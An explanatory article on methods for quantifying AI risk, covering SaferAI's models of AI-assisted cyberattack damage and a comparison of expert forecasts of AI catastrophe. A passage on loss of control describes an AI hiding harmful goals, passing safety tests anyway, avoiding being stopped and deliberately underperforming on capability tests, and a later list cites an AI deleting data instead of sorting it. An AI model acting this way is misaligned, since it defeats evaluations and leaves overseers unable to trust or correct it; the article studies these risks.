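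The researchers broke attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as gaining access and moving through a network. They generally included a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. When attackers have alternatives, their chance of success depends on whether they can try more than one. If a group has a 30% chance of getting in by email and an independent 30% chance of getting in through a software flaw, its chance of getting in is 51% if it can try both, but 30% if it must pick one.

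The baseline for ransomware against small companies shows how much judgement such a model needs. Murray and colleagues started from an estimate of 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware supplied by others. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of around ten people, that 40% of those groups (80) attacked companies of the right size, and that 40% of those (32) both stole and encrypted data. They also assumed that 29% of the 32, or about ten, got in through flaws in software exposed to the internet. Some of these percentages come from surveys of attacks rather than groups, and the calculation doesn't easily account for groups that use several methods. The researchers' range for the number of groups is one to 40.

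They estimated that each group makes 200 attempts a year and succeeds in 6.4% of them. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and $165,000 in ransom, since roughly 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The total is:

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year

As a check, the researchers scaled up the implied ransom income to all affiliates and got about $600 million a year, compared with the estimated $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024. Such a comparison can reveal a large error, but many combinations of attempts and success rates would give the same income.

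The researchers also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice mistakes. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

### From test scores to uplift

Nobody has measured how often criminals succeed with each AI model, so Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, as indirect evidence. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes in which companies pay outsiders to find them.

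The researchers linked each factor to one of the two benchmarks. They used BountyBench to inform their estimates for the number of groups, the number of attempts and the early steps of an attack, and Cybench for the later steps and the damage. Some of the links are weak. For example, they used Cybench to help estimate whether a victim pays the ransom, on the grounds that its cryptography tasks give some idea of how well an attacker could lock files. Neither benchmark tests how well a model can deceive people.

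Experts then estimated what a given score would mean for an attack. A typical question was how likely a group would be to get into a network if a certain task were the hardest that its AI model could solve. The researchers followed a procedure called IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them.
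2. The experts discuss their reasons with one another.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The researchers combine the second estimates.

For example, an expert might estimate 60% and be 80% confident that the value lies between 45% and 75%. Two experts can discover in the discussion that they had different attacks in mind, and the private second round reduces the pressure to agree.

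The procedure is slow. The ransomware model has ten factors and five levels of difficulty for each benchmark, so each expert had to make 50 estimates twice. SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They covered only ransomware attacks on small companies, and this took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by asking Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer in five roles, such as malware analyst and network defence specialist. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

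All the estimates assume that attackers can use the AI model without restrictions. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could add the probability that attackers get past the safeguards. In the invented example, if that probability were 25%, the expected damage would be 0.25 × $389 million + 0.75 × $100 million, or about $172 million. The safeguards would then reduce the expected damage by about $217 million a year.

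### From single estimates to a range

The researchers put the estimates into a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect each variable to the ones it depends on. Each variable has a probability distribution that changes with the values of the variables pointing to it. In the ransomware model, arrows run from the two benchmark scores to the number of groups, the steps of the attack and the other factors. If a new AI model scores higher on a benchmark, an analyst can enter the new score and get a new estimate of the damage without asking the experts again.

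The network shows which estimates depend on which, and the researchers used *Monte Carlo sampling* to combine the experts' ranges. Multiplying all the lowest values would give a figure that is far too low, because the factors are unlikely to all be at their minimum. In Monte Carlo sampling, a computer draws a random value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values and records the result. One draw might be 15 groups, 80 attempts, a 10% chance of success and $0.9 million per success, which gives $108 million. Another might be 50 groups, 100 attempts, 25% and $1.5 million, which gives $1.9 billion. After 100,000 draws, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is.

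In each draw, the computer uses only one expert's estimates. Suppose one expert expects 100 groups, each with a 5% chance of success, and another expects 10 groups, each with a 50% chance. If each group attacks once, both experts expect five successes. Mixing their estimates could produce 50 successes or 0.5, which neither expert believes.

For ransomware against small companies, the simulated experts' estimates gave these results:

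| AI that attackers use | 5% chance that damage is below | Most likely damage | 5% chance that damage is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best scores as of October 2025 | $8.8 million a year | $103 million a year | $1.75 billion a year |
| Able to solve the hardest tasks | $30 million a year | $196 million a year | $2.9 billion a year |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. (The baseline of $102 million is a simple product of best guesses, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures in the table.)

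These ranges describe uncertainty about the average yearly damage. Unlike Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve, they don't show how likely an unusually bad year is. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks with rare, extreme outcomes, and recommend modelling those separately.

### What the study found

Murray and colleagues found that the best AI of October 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was in phishing by amateurs. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. AI able to solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks raised the estimates further.

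The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies. One reason was that the simulated experts predicted AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The other reason was a quirk of the method, in that the baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of very high values, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower and more even ranges.

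This can reduce an average. For quantities such as damage, the researchers calculate the mean as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. For example, if the baseline damage is between zero and $14 million and most likely $1 million, the mean is $3 million. If the estimate with AI is between zero and $4.2 million and most likely $1.2 million, the mean is $1.5 million. The most likely damage has risen by 20%, but the mean has halved. The same effect may have hidden part of the increase in the other seven scenarios, so the count of seven is less informative than it looks.

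Ransomware against small companies is the only scenario with estimates from both human and simulated experts. Their probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, such as the number of groups, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. These gaps grow when the factors are multiplied. If one panel's estimates of groups, attempts and damage are each half those of another, its total is an eighth as large. In the study, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

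This matters because at least eight of the nine results depend on simulated experts. Their estimates may be too low, but the human experts are not a reliable standard either. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. They also differed greatly in whether they gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The direction of the results is more believable, especially for phishing, where AI models already write convincing personal emails.

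The study's "current" AI is also out of date. It solved 55% of the Cybench tasks that Anthropic ran and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has since solved all 35 Cybench tasks that the company uses, on every attempt, so Cybench can no longer distinguish between the best models. The 12.5% on BountyBench came from an OpenAI model, and the benchmark's public ranking already lacked newer models when SaferAI used it.

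Other evidence suggests that the best models have moved well beyond that level. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview can find complex flaws and combine them into complete attacks, and calls this a "step-change" from earlier models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

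A perfect Cybench score is not enough to update SaferAI's ransomware estimate, because the number of groups and attempts depends on BountyBench. The experts' estimates also rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. Even with a new score, the risk model could not represent any ability beyond solving the hardest task. SaferAI required benchmarks that the best AI models had not yet mastered, so it now needs to replace at least one, and experts would have to re-estimate every factor linked to that benchmark.

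### Small steps or the total?

SaferAI's researchers ask experts about many small steps and calculate the total themselves. In an online discussion of the method, one critic argued that it would be more accurate to describe the AI model to the experts and ask them directly how much damage it would do.

The critic's main reason was that multiplying a few factors leaves out considerations that could change the answer completely. If attacks became very profitable, many more people might attempt them. If losses grew, companies would spend more on defence, and governments might step in. Attackers might also run out of easy targets. Experts can account for these effects when they estimate the total, but not when they estimate a single step.

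The researchers replied that, in their experience, experts find narrow questions easier to answer. They cited a textbook on expert judgement that refers to three studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question down led to better estimates. They also argued that experts who estimate a total may each imagine a different scenario, so nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about the question. Defenders also need to know which step contributes most, and a single total doesn't show that.

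The critic doubted that agreement on small questions is an advantage. If experts agree on every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the way the researchers combine the steps. The model would then make their uncertainty harder to see without reducing it. The researchers conceded that errors in combining the steps might cancel out the benefit of asking narrower questions. They said they would like to try both approaches but had lacked the time and money.

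Murray and colleagues describe a similar trade-off. Someone estimating whether a state's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything they know about past attacks. If researchers instead divide that step into specific techniques, they will miss some of the ways hackers could get in.

Asking for both would show how much the disagreement matters. Suppose an expert's estimates for the individual steps imply damage of $389 million, but the same expert estimates a total of $150 million because they expect companies to improve their defences. The $239 million gap is a rough measure of what the model leaves out, and the researchers can ask about defences directly. This would keep the detail that defenders need without hiding the disagreement, though it would not show which figure is closer to the truth. The critic also supported asking experts to explain their totals, with explicit models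 where useful, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

### What the models leave out

The models treat most factors as independent once the benchmark score is known. For example, they don't allow for a higher success rate attracting more criminals. Suppose each group makes 50 attempts a year, and two situations are equally likely. In one, 10 groups succeed in 5% of attempts, and in the other, 30 groups succeed in 15%. The two situations lead to 25 and 225 successes a year, an average of 125. Multiplying the average number of groups (20) by 50 attempts and the average success rate (10%) gives only 100. Treating the factors as independent therefore underestimates the damage by a fifth in this example.

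Statistical methods can represent such links, but experts would have to estimate how strong they are. Other kinds of detail also quickly add to the experts' work. If a factor depends on one benchmark with five levels, an expert needs to make five estimates. If it depends on two such benchmarks, the expert needs to make 25, one for each combination of levels.

The models also assume that defences stay the same. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This simplification was reasonable in 2025 but is less reasonable now. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI have started using their most advanced models to make critical software more secure, and the number of serious flaws reported each month has risen far above its previous record. Companies can fix a flaw once it is reported, but attackers can also use it to break into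 any company that hasn't fixed it.

In the invented example, better defences that cut the chance of getting into a network from 60% to 30% would halve the damage to about $194 million. To return the damage to the original $100 million, defenders would have to cut the overall success rate from 18% to less than 5%, because more groups would still be making more attempts.

SaferAI has not yet tested the models' predictions against real incidents, which is the most important gap. Murray and colleagues point out that using numbers makes this test possible. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures barely change, the researchers should revise the model, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute. But AI and attackers' behaviour are changing together, so it is difficult to attribute a rise in attacks to a particular level of AI. The researchers propose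 publishing predictions before controlled trials of AI assistance, which would avoid this problem for the steps the trials can cover.

### Bands and costs

Given the range for ransomware, precise estimates may not be worth the effort. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses broad bands of likelihood and severity instead. Engineers can estimate the risk of a power network from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and switches, but an AI model has no parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change with further training. The paper compares assessing an AI model to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

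Their assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace possible paths to harm in both directions, from the system to society and back. They then place each path in a band and record the evidence and assumptions behind it. Murray and colleagues summarise the formula for likelihood as:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

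Suppose one assessor estimates these at 80%, 10% and 5%, which gives 0.4%. Another chooses 50%, 5% and 8%, which gives 0.2%. They disagree about every step, but both results fall in a band from 0.1% to 1%, so they can agree on the rating.

Bands make it practical to cover many more risks than SaferAI's nine scenarios do. Those scenarios don't add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks, and SaferAI's ransomware baseline covers only about ten groups. But if each band covers a factor of ten, two risks that differ almost tenfold can get the same rating, as in a risk matrix. An estimate can also be too uncertain to fit in one band. If the first band started at $1 million, SaferAI's range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion would touch four bands.

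An assessor could use bands to look for dangerous paths and then model the most important ones in detail. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly proposes adding Bayesian networks to the paths that a broader assessment identified.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead measure how much time, money and expertise an attack takes. They examined more than 12,000 real cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They looked for bottlenecks, the stages where attackers need the most of these resources, and for tests of how much AI would reduce that need. They compare this approach to measuring inflation with a basket of goods. The model they tested, an early version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of 50 challenges. They concluded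 that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale.

For example, suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 to find and exploit a software flaw and $10,000 to research the target. If AI cuts the cost of the first task by 90%, the attack costs $46,000. A 90% cut in research costs would reduce the total only to $91,000. Defenders should therefore worry more about AI that can find and exploit flaws, even if another model scores higher on research.

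Estimating costs also helps address the critic's point about profit. If one attack in ten earns a $500,000 ransom, an attempt brings in $50,000 on average. Attackers lose money if an attempt costs $100,000 but make money if it costs $46,000, so the number of attacks could rise suddenly once the cost falls below $50,000. A model in which attempts increase smoothly with AI ability would leave out this jump.

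However, a fall in costs doesn't show how many people will attack or how much damage they will do. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate probabilities because they can combine probabilities directly, while costs require putting a price on time and knowledge, but they consider the two approaches complementary. Cost seems most useful for estimating the number of attempts, which SaferAI's experts otherwise have to judge with little data.

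### Risks that resist modelling

Ransomware is one of the easier AI risks to model because criminals have carried out thousands of attacks and victims can estimate much of the damage in money. For many other risks, at least one factor in the calculation has no reliable baseline estimate.

A completely new kind of attack has a baseline of zero. Murray and colleagues use the example of amateur hackers attacking a uranium processing plant. If none do so today, doubling or tripling that number still gives zero, so experts have to come up with an absolute figure for a world with AI.

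For biological weapons, the absence of attacks in recent years puts an upper limit on the baseline but gives little information about how many people are close to trying. The average damage may also depend mostly on a very rare pandemic. If 999 attacks in 1,000 kill ten people each and one kills ten million, the average is about 10,000 deaths per attack, almost all from the one case that experts find hardest to estimate.

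Gradual harms fit the method poorly because they don't have a clear attempt, success or end. For example, an AI system that slowly reduces hiring in a profession has no equivalent of the number of attacks per year. Murray and colleagues don't claim that the method works for bias or disruption of the labour market.

Loss of control is the hardest risk to model because it has no baseline, since AI systems can't escape human control in a world without AI, and no past catastrophes from which to estimate how often a dangerous attempt succeeds. Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that a model has harmful goals, a 50% chance that it passes its safety tests anyway, a 20% chance that it gets the access it needs and a 10% chance that people fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives 0.1%. But a model that is good at hiding its goals would be more likely both to pass the tests and to avoid being stopped.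 If those two probabilities were 90% and 80%, the result would be 1.4%.

The model being assessed could also distort the evidence by deliberately doing badly on capability tests, which would make every estimate based on its scores too low. Murray and colleagues expect that, in larger networks, the probability that a model is hiding its ability would outweigh every other factor. This problem is much less serious for ordinary misuse, because a criminal can't lower an AI model's benchmark score.

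SaferAI's researchers wrote in their paper that they believed the method would also work for loss of control, but they have since said that they are taking a much more qualitative approach to it. Jan and Charbel, who encourage more people to work on risk modelling, similarly write that many essential risks still lack a solid model and that most existing models are open to harsh criticism.

This is awkward for regulators, because the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to use state-of-the-art risk modelling, including for loss of control. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is. They note that most work on catastrophic AI risks is still qualitative, with few ways to assign probabilities to scenarios or compare their importance. A developer can still map the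 steps by which it might lose control of a model and look for places to add safeguards, but anyone who wants an overall probability mostly has to rely on expert forecasts of the final outcome.

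## Can expert forecasts of AI catastrophe be compared?

Forecasts can be compared only if they answer the same question, and most published forecasts of AI catastrophe don't. In a 2022 tournament, experienced forecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the median audience member put the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% to 60%. The second figure is about 500,000 times the first, but the tournament question covered only extinction within about eight years, while the Harvard question set no deadline, also counted disempowerment and referred to "unimpeded" AI.

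Every forecast of AI catastrophe has an outcome, a cause, a deadline and conditions that the forecaster assumes. A difference in any of these can affect the forecast as much as a difference of opinion about AI.

### The questions and the answers

In autumn 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, about 15% of those it had contacted. Katja Grace and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Participants who were asked about extinction saw one of three versions of the question. The first asked about "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second named humans' inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and the third added a deadline of 100 years.

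The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. They worked in teams, explained their forecasts and could win prizes for persuasive reasons. Rose Hadshar's write-up of the AI results with the institute gives separate figures for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period and for extinction, defined to include a fall in the population to below 5,000.

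The philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead broke the problem into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
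| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Hadshar lists Carlsmith's 14% among forecasts of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and notes how he defined it. However, his fourth step concerns $1 trillion of damage, which a system could do without killing anyone.

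The newest forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's answers from May and June 2026. Panelists answered some questions assuming either "slow" progress, in which AI is a capable assistant by 2030, or "rapid" progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

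All the results below are medians unless marked otherwise. Where a cell has three figures, they are for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

| Forecast | Outcome | Cause | Deadline | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, first version | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Future AI advances | None | None | 5% (mean 16.2%) |
| AI Impacts, second version | Same | Humans unable to control advanced AI | None | None | 10% (mean 19.4%) |
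| AI Impacts, third version | Same | Future AI advances | 100 years | None | 5% (mean 14.4%) |
| Tournament, catastrophe | Over 10% of people die within five years | AI | 2030, 2050, 2100 | None | Superforecasters: 0.01%, 0.73%, 2.13%. AI experts: 0.35%, 5%, 12% |
| Tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI | 2030, 2050, 2100 | None | Superforecasters: 0.0001%, 0.03%, 0.38%. AI experts: 0.02%, 1.1%, 3% |
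| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe through disempowerment | AI that seeks power | 2070 | None | 5% (one person) |
| Harvard audience | As in AI Impacts, first version | AI advances | None | "Unimpeded" | 40–60% (mean 50.5%) |
| LEAP experts, catastrophe | Over 10% of people die within five years | AI | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Slow progress | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
| LEAP experts, catastrophe | Same | AI | 2030, 2050, 2100 | Rapid progress | 1%, 5%, 10% |
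| LEAP, smaller event | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | AI | 2050 | None | Experts: 62%. Superforecasters: 70%. Public: 35% |

Forecasts of AI catastrophe depend heavily on how much harm counts as a catastrophe. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, but only a 1% to 5% chance of one that kills about 800 million people.

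The deadline in a forecast can matter even more. The tournament's superforecasters thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about 200 times as likely as one by 2030, so quoting the 2030 figure as "the risk from AI" leaves out almost all of the risk they expected by 2100.

People can easily leave out a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. The LEAP experts' forecast for 2100 is 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so an overall forecast also requires the chance of each scenario. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave a 23% chance to rapid progress and 28% to slow progress, which leaves 49% for something in between. If the risk in the middle scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between about 4% and 8%. This estimate is rough because it mixes averages with medians from a different survey. One reader also disputes the 23% and 28%, arguing that the institute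 may have misreported the answers to that question.

The cause of a catastrophe can also be unclear. If a false alarm from an AI system starts a nuclear war, one forecaster may count it as an AI catastrophe and another as a nuclear one. Some LEAP experts argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe that doesn't involve it. Under rapid progress, the median forecast for 2100 was 15% for a catastrophe from any cause and 10% for one caused by AI. Part of that 10% may be risk that other people would attribute to war or disease.

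### When the wording moves the answers

The AI Impacts survey included a direct test of how wording affects forecasts. One group of participants estimated the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment, and another estimated the probability that losing control of AI would. The second estimate should be lower, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause these outcomes, but its median was higher, at 10% instead of 5%. The medians alone could mislead, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a small shift can move the median from one round number to the next. But the mean was also higher, at 19.4% instead of 16.2%. Given the number of participants and the spread of their answers, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the groups were otherwise alike. A likely explanation is that naming a specific way for things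 to go wrong makes it easier to picture.

The 100-year deadline left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Either the researchers expect most of the danger to come within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute showed the same group example probabilities, such as the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

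That follow-up changed the format and added examples of rare events, so we can't tell which mattered more. Nobody has reported the same test on experts. Grace and colleagues suggest that experts' knowledge and training with numbers might reduce the effect, and in their survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. But the effect on graduates is so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If changing the format lowered an expert's answer only a hundredfold, 3% would become 0.03%.

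The Harvard survey can't show how the word "unimpeded" affected the answers, because no group answered the question without it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also attributes the high answers to a self-selected audience, the use of ranges instead of free answers, and more than two years of AI progress since the AI Impacts survey.

### A panel on 24 risks

Most forecasts treat AI as a single danger. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 separate risks taken from the MIT repository. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The first round took place in September 2025 and the other two in October and November, and 214 people completed all three.

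Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues kept the second description brief to avoid steering the answers, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

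"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. These are the average probabilities of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI | 21.5% | 12% |
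| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

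Combining these estimates into one probability of catastrophe would be wrong because the risks are not independent and some overlap. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI fits under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability and warn readers not to infer a high one.

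The Delphi study's figures are also far above the tournament's 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, mainly because the two define "catastrophic" differently. The tournament required about 800 million deaths, 800 times the Delphi study's threshold, and had no financial threshold. A loss of $100 billion is enough to reach the Delphi study's highest level, but in LEAP it is enough for the smaller of two events.

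The financial threshold of $100 billion may be easier to reach than it looks. The LEAP survey cites nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025, or about $105 billion over five years at that rate. AI causes only part of those losses, but an expert who added up worldwide losses over five years could reach the threshold through ordinary fraud, while another might have imagined one enormous attack. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts may have focused on different kinds of harm, and that inescapable authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

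The choice of panel probably raised the figures too. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. The panel's estimates seem most useful for comparing risks and for showing where experts expect mitigation to help. With mitigation, for instance, the estimate for competition between developers falls by ten percentage points and the estimate for the centralisation of power by seven. The absolute levels are less useful because they depend heavily on what each expert took "catastrophic" to mean.

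### Combining forecasts

Another difference is that the Delphi study reports means, while the tournament reports medians. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are usually lopsided, with many low answers and a few very high ones that pull the mean above the median. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean answer to the first question was more than three times the median.

Three forecasts of 1%, 5% and 50% have a mean of 18.7% and a median of 5%. (The figures in this section's worked examples are invented unless a source is named.) A third way to combine them is to take the *geometric mean of odds*. A probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053, while 1% gives about 0.010 and 50% gives 1. The cube root of the product of these three odds is 0.081, which converts back to a probability of 7.5%.

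Now suppose the most optimistic forecaster changes 1% to 0.0001%:

| Rule | 1%, 5% and 50% | 0.0001%, 5% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 7.5% | 0.37% |

The mean barely changes, because the highest forecast largely determines it. The geometric mean of odds falls by a factor of 20, and it would fall to zero if anyone answered 0%. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. An organisation that chose the aggregation rule after seeing the forecasts could report almost any figure it liked.

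The right rule depends on why the forecasts differ. If we think one of the three people has the correct probability but have no idea which, we should use the mean. This is like picking one of three baskets at random and drawing a coupon from it, where 1%, 5% and 50% of the coupons in the respective baskets are winners. The chance of winning is the mean of the three, 18.7%. The geometric mean of odds suits cases where everyone has looked at much the same evidence, but some have overestimated its strength and others have underestimated it.

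Carlsmith used a single probability for each step of his argument. *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), an essay by Froolow on the Effective Altruism Forum, used a range of estimates for each step of a similar argument and combined them by Monte Carlo sampling, as SaferAI did for ransomware. Most draws gave a low total risk and a few gave a high one. Froolow summarised them with the geometric mean of odds and got a much lower figure than the usual estimates.

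The objection is that the draws represent different situations we might be in, not rival forecasts of the same thing, so the overall chance of catastrophe is their ordinary mean. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 30%. In 1,000 such cases, we should expect about one catastrophe among the 900 safer ones and 30 among the other 100, so the overall risk is about 3.1%. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.18%, about 17 times too low.

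The essay is right, though, that a minority of cases accounts for most of the average. Finding out which case we are in would be very useful.

A combined figure also doesn't show how much the forecasters disagree. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* reports that AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within about five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Publishing the individual forecasts anonymously lets readers combine them using whichever rule they think is right.

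### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore these forecasts. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways.

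An *inductive* estimate relies on similar past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no similar past cases for extinction caused by AI. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

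A *deductive* estimate relies on a trusted model of how the world works. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, although nobody has recorded one, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how size relates to frequency. No comparable model connects today's AI systems to future ones, because the outcome depends on technical progress and on what governments do.

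That leaves *subjective* estimates, which rest on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call them guesses and point to how widely they vary. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. Participants had months to persuade one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views.

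Narayanan and Kapoor show why track records, which normally help us decide which forecasters to trust, can't do so for AI catastrophe. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except for never going below 1%. The second might overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but such events happen so rarely that the two would have nearly the same score. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

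They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to forecast it. The tournament provides some evidence of this. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes such risks seriously, according to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that quotes the institute's report.

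Track records are also poor at exposing forecasts that are too low. Suppose someone gives a probability of one in a million to each of 50 independent events that actually have a 1% chance. There is a 61% chance that none of them happens, and if so, the forecaster's record will look excellent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider underestimates outside the scope of their argument because they place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. That is a political view, and someone who places the burden on developers could accept all their points about evidence and reach the opposite conclusion.

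The law professor Matthew Tokson replied to them on the website Lawfare. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that governments have long regulated risks they could not calculate, such as pandemics and climate change. He also denies that AI extinction has no precedents. It may be unique as a whole, but its parts are not:

- AI already outperforms people at many particular tasks, and its abilities have grown quickly.
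- AI systems have often pursued something other than what their designers wanted. One that had to sort data quickly deleted the data instead.
- More capable species have displaced less capable ones, and extinctions now happen 100 to 1,000 times as often as before humans dominated the planet.

Forecasters can estimate each part from such cases, Tokson says, and multiply the results.

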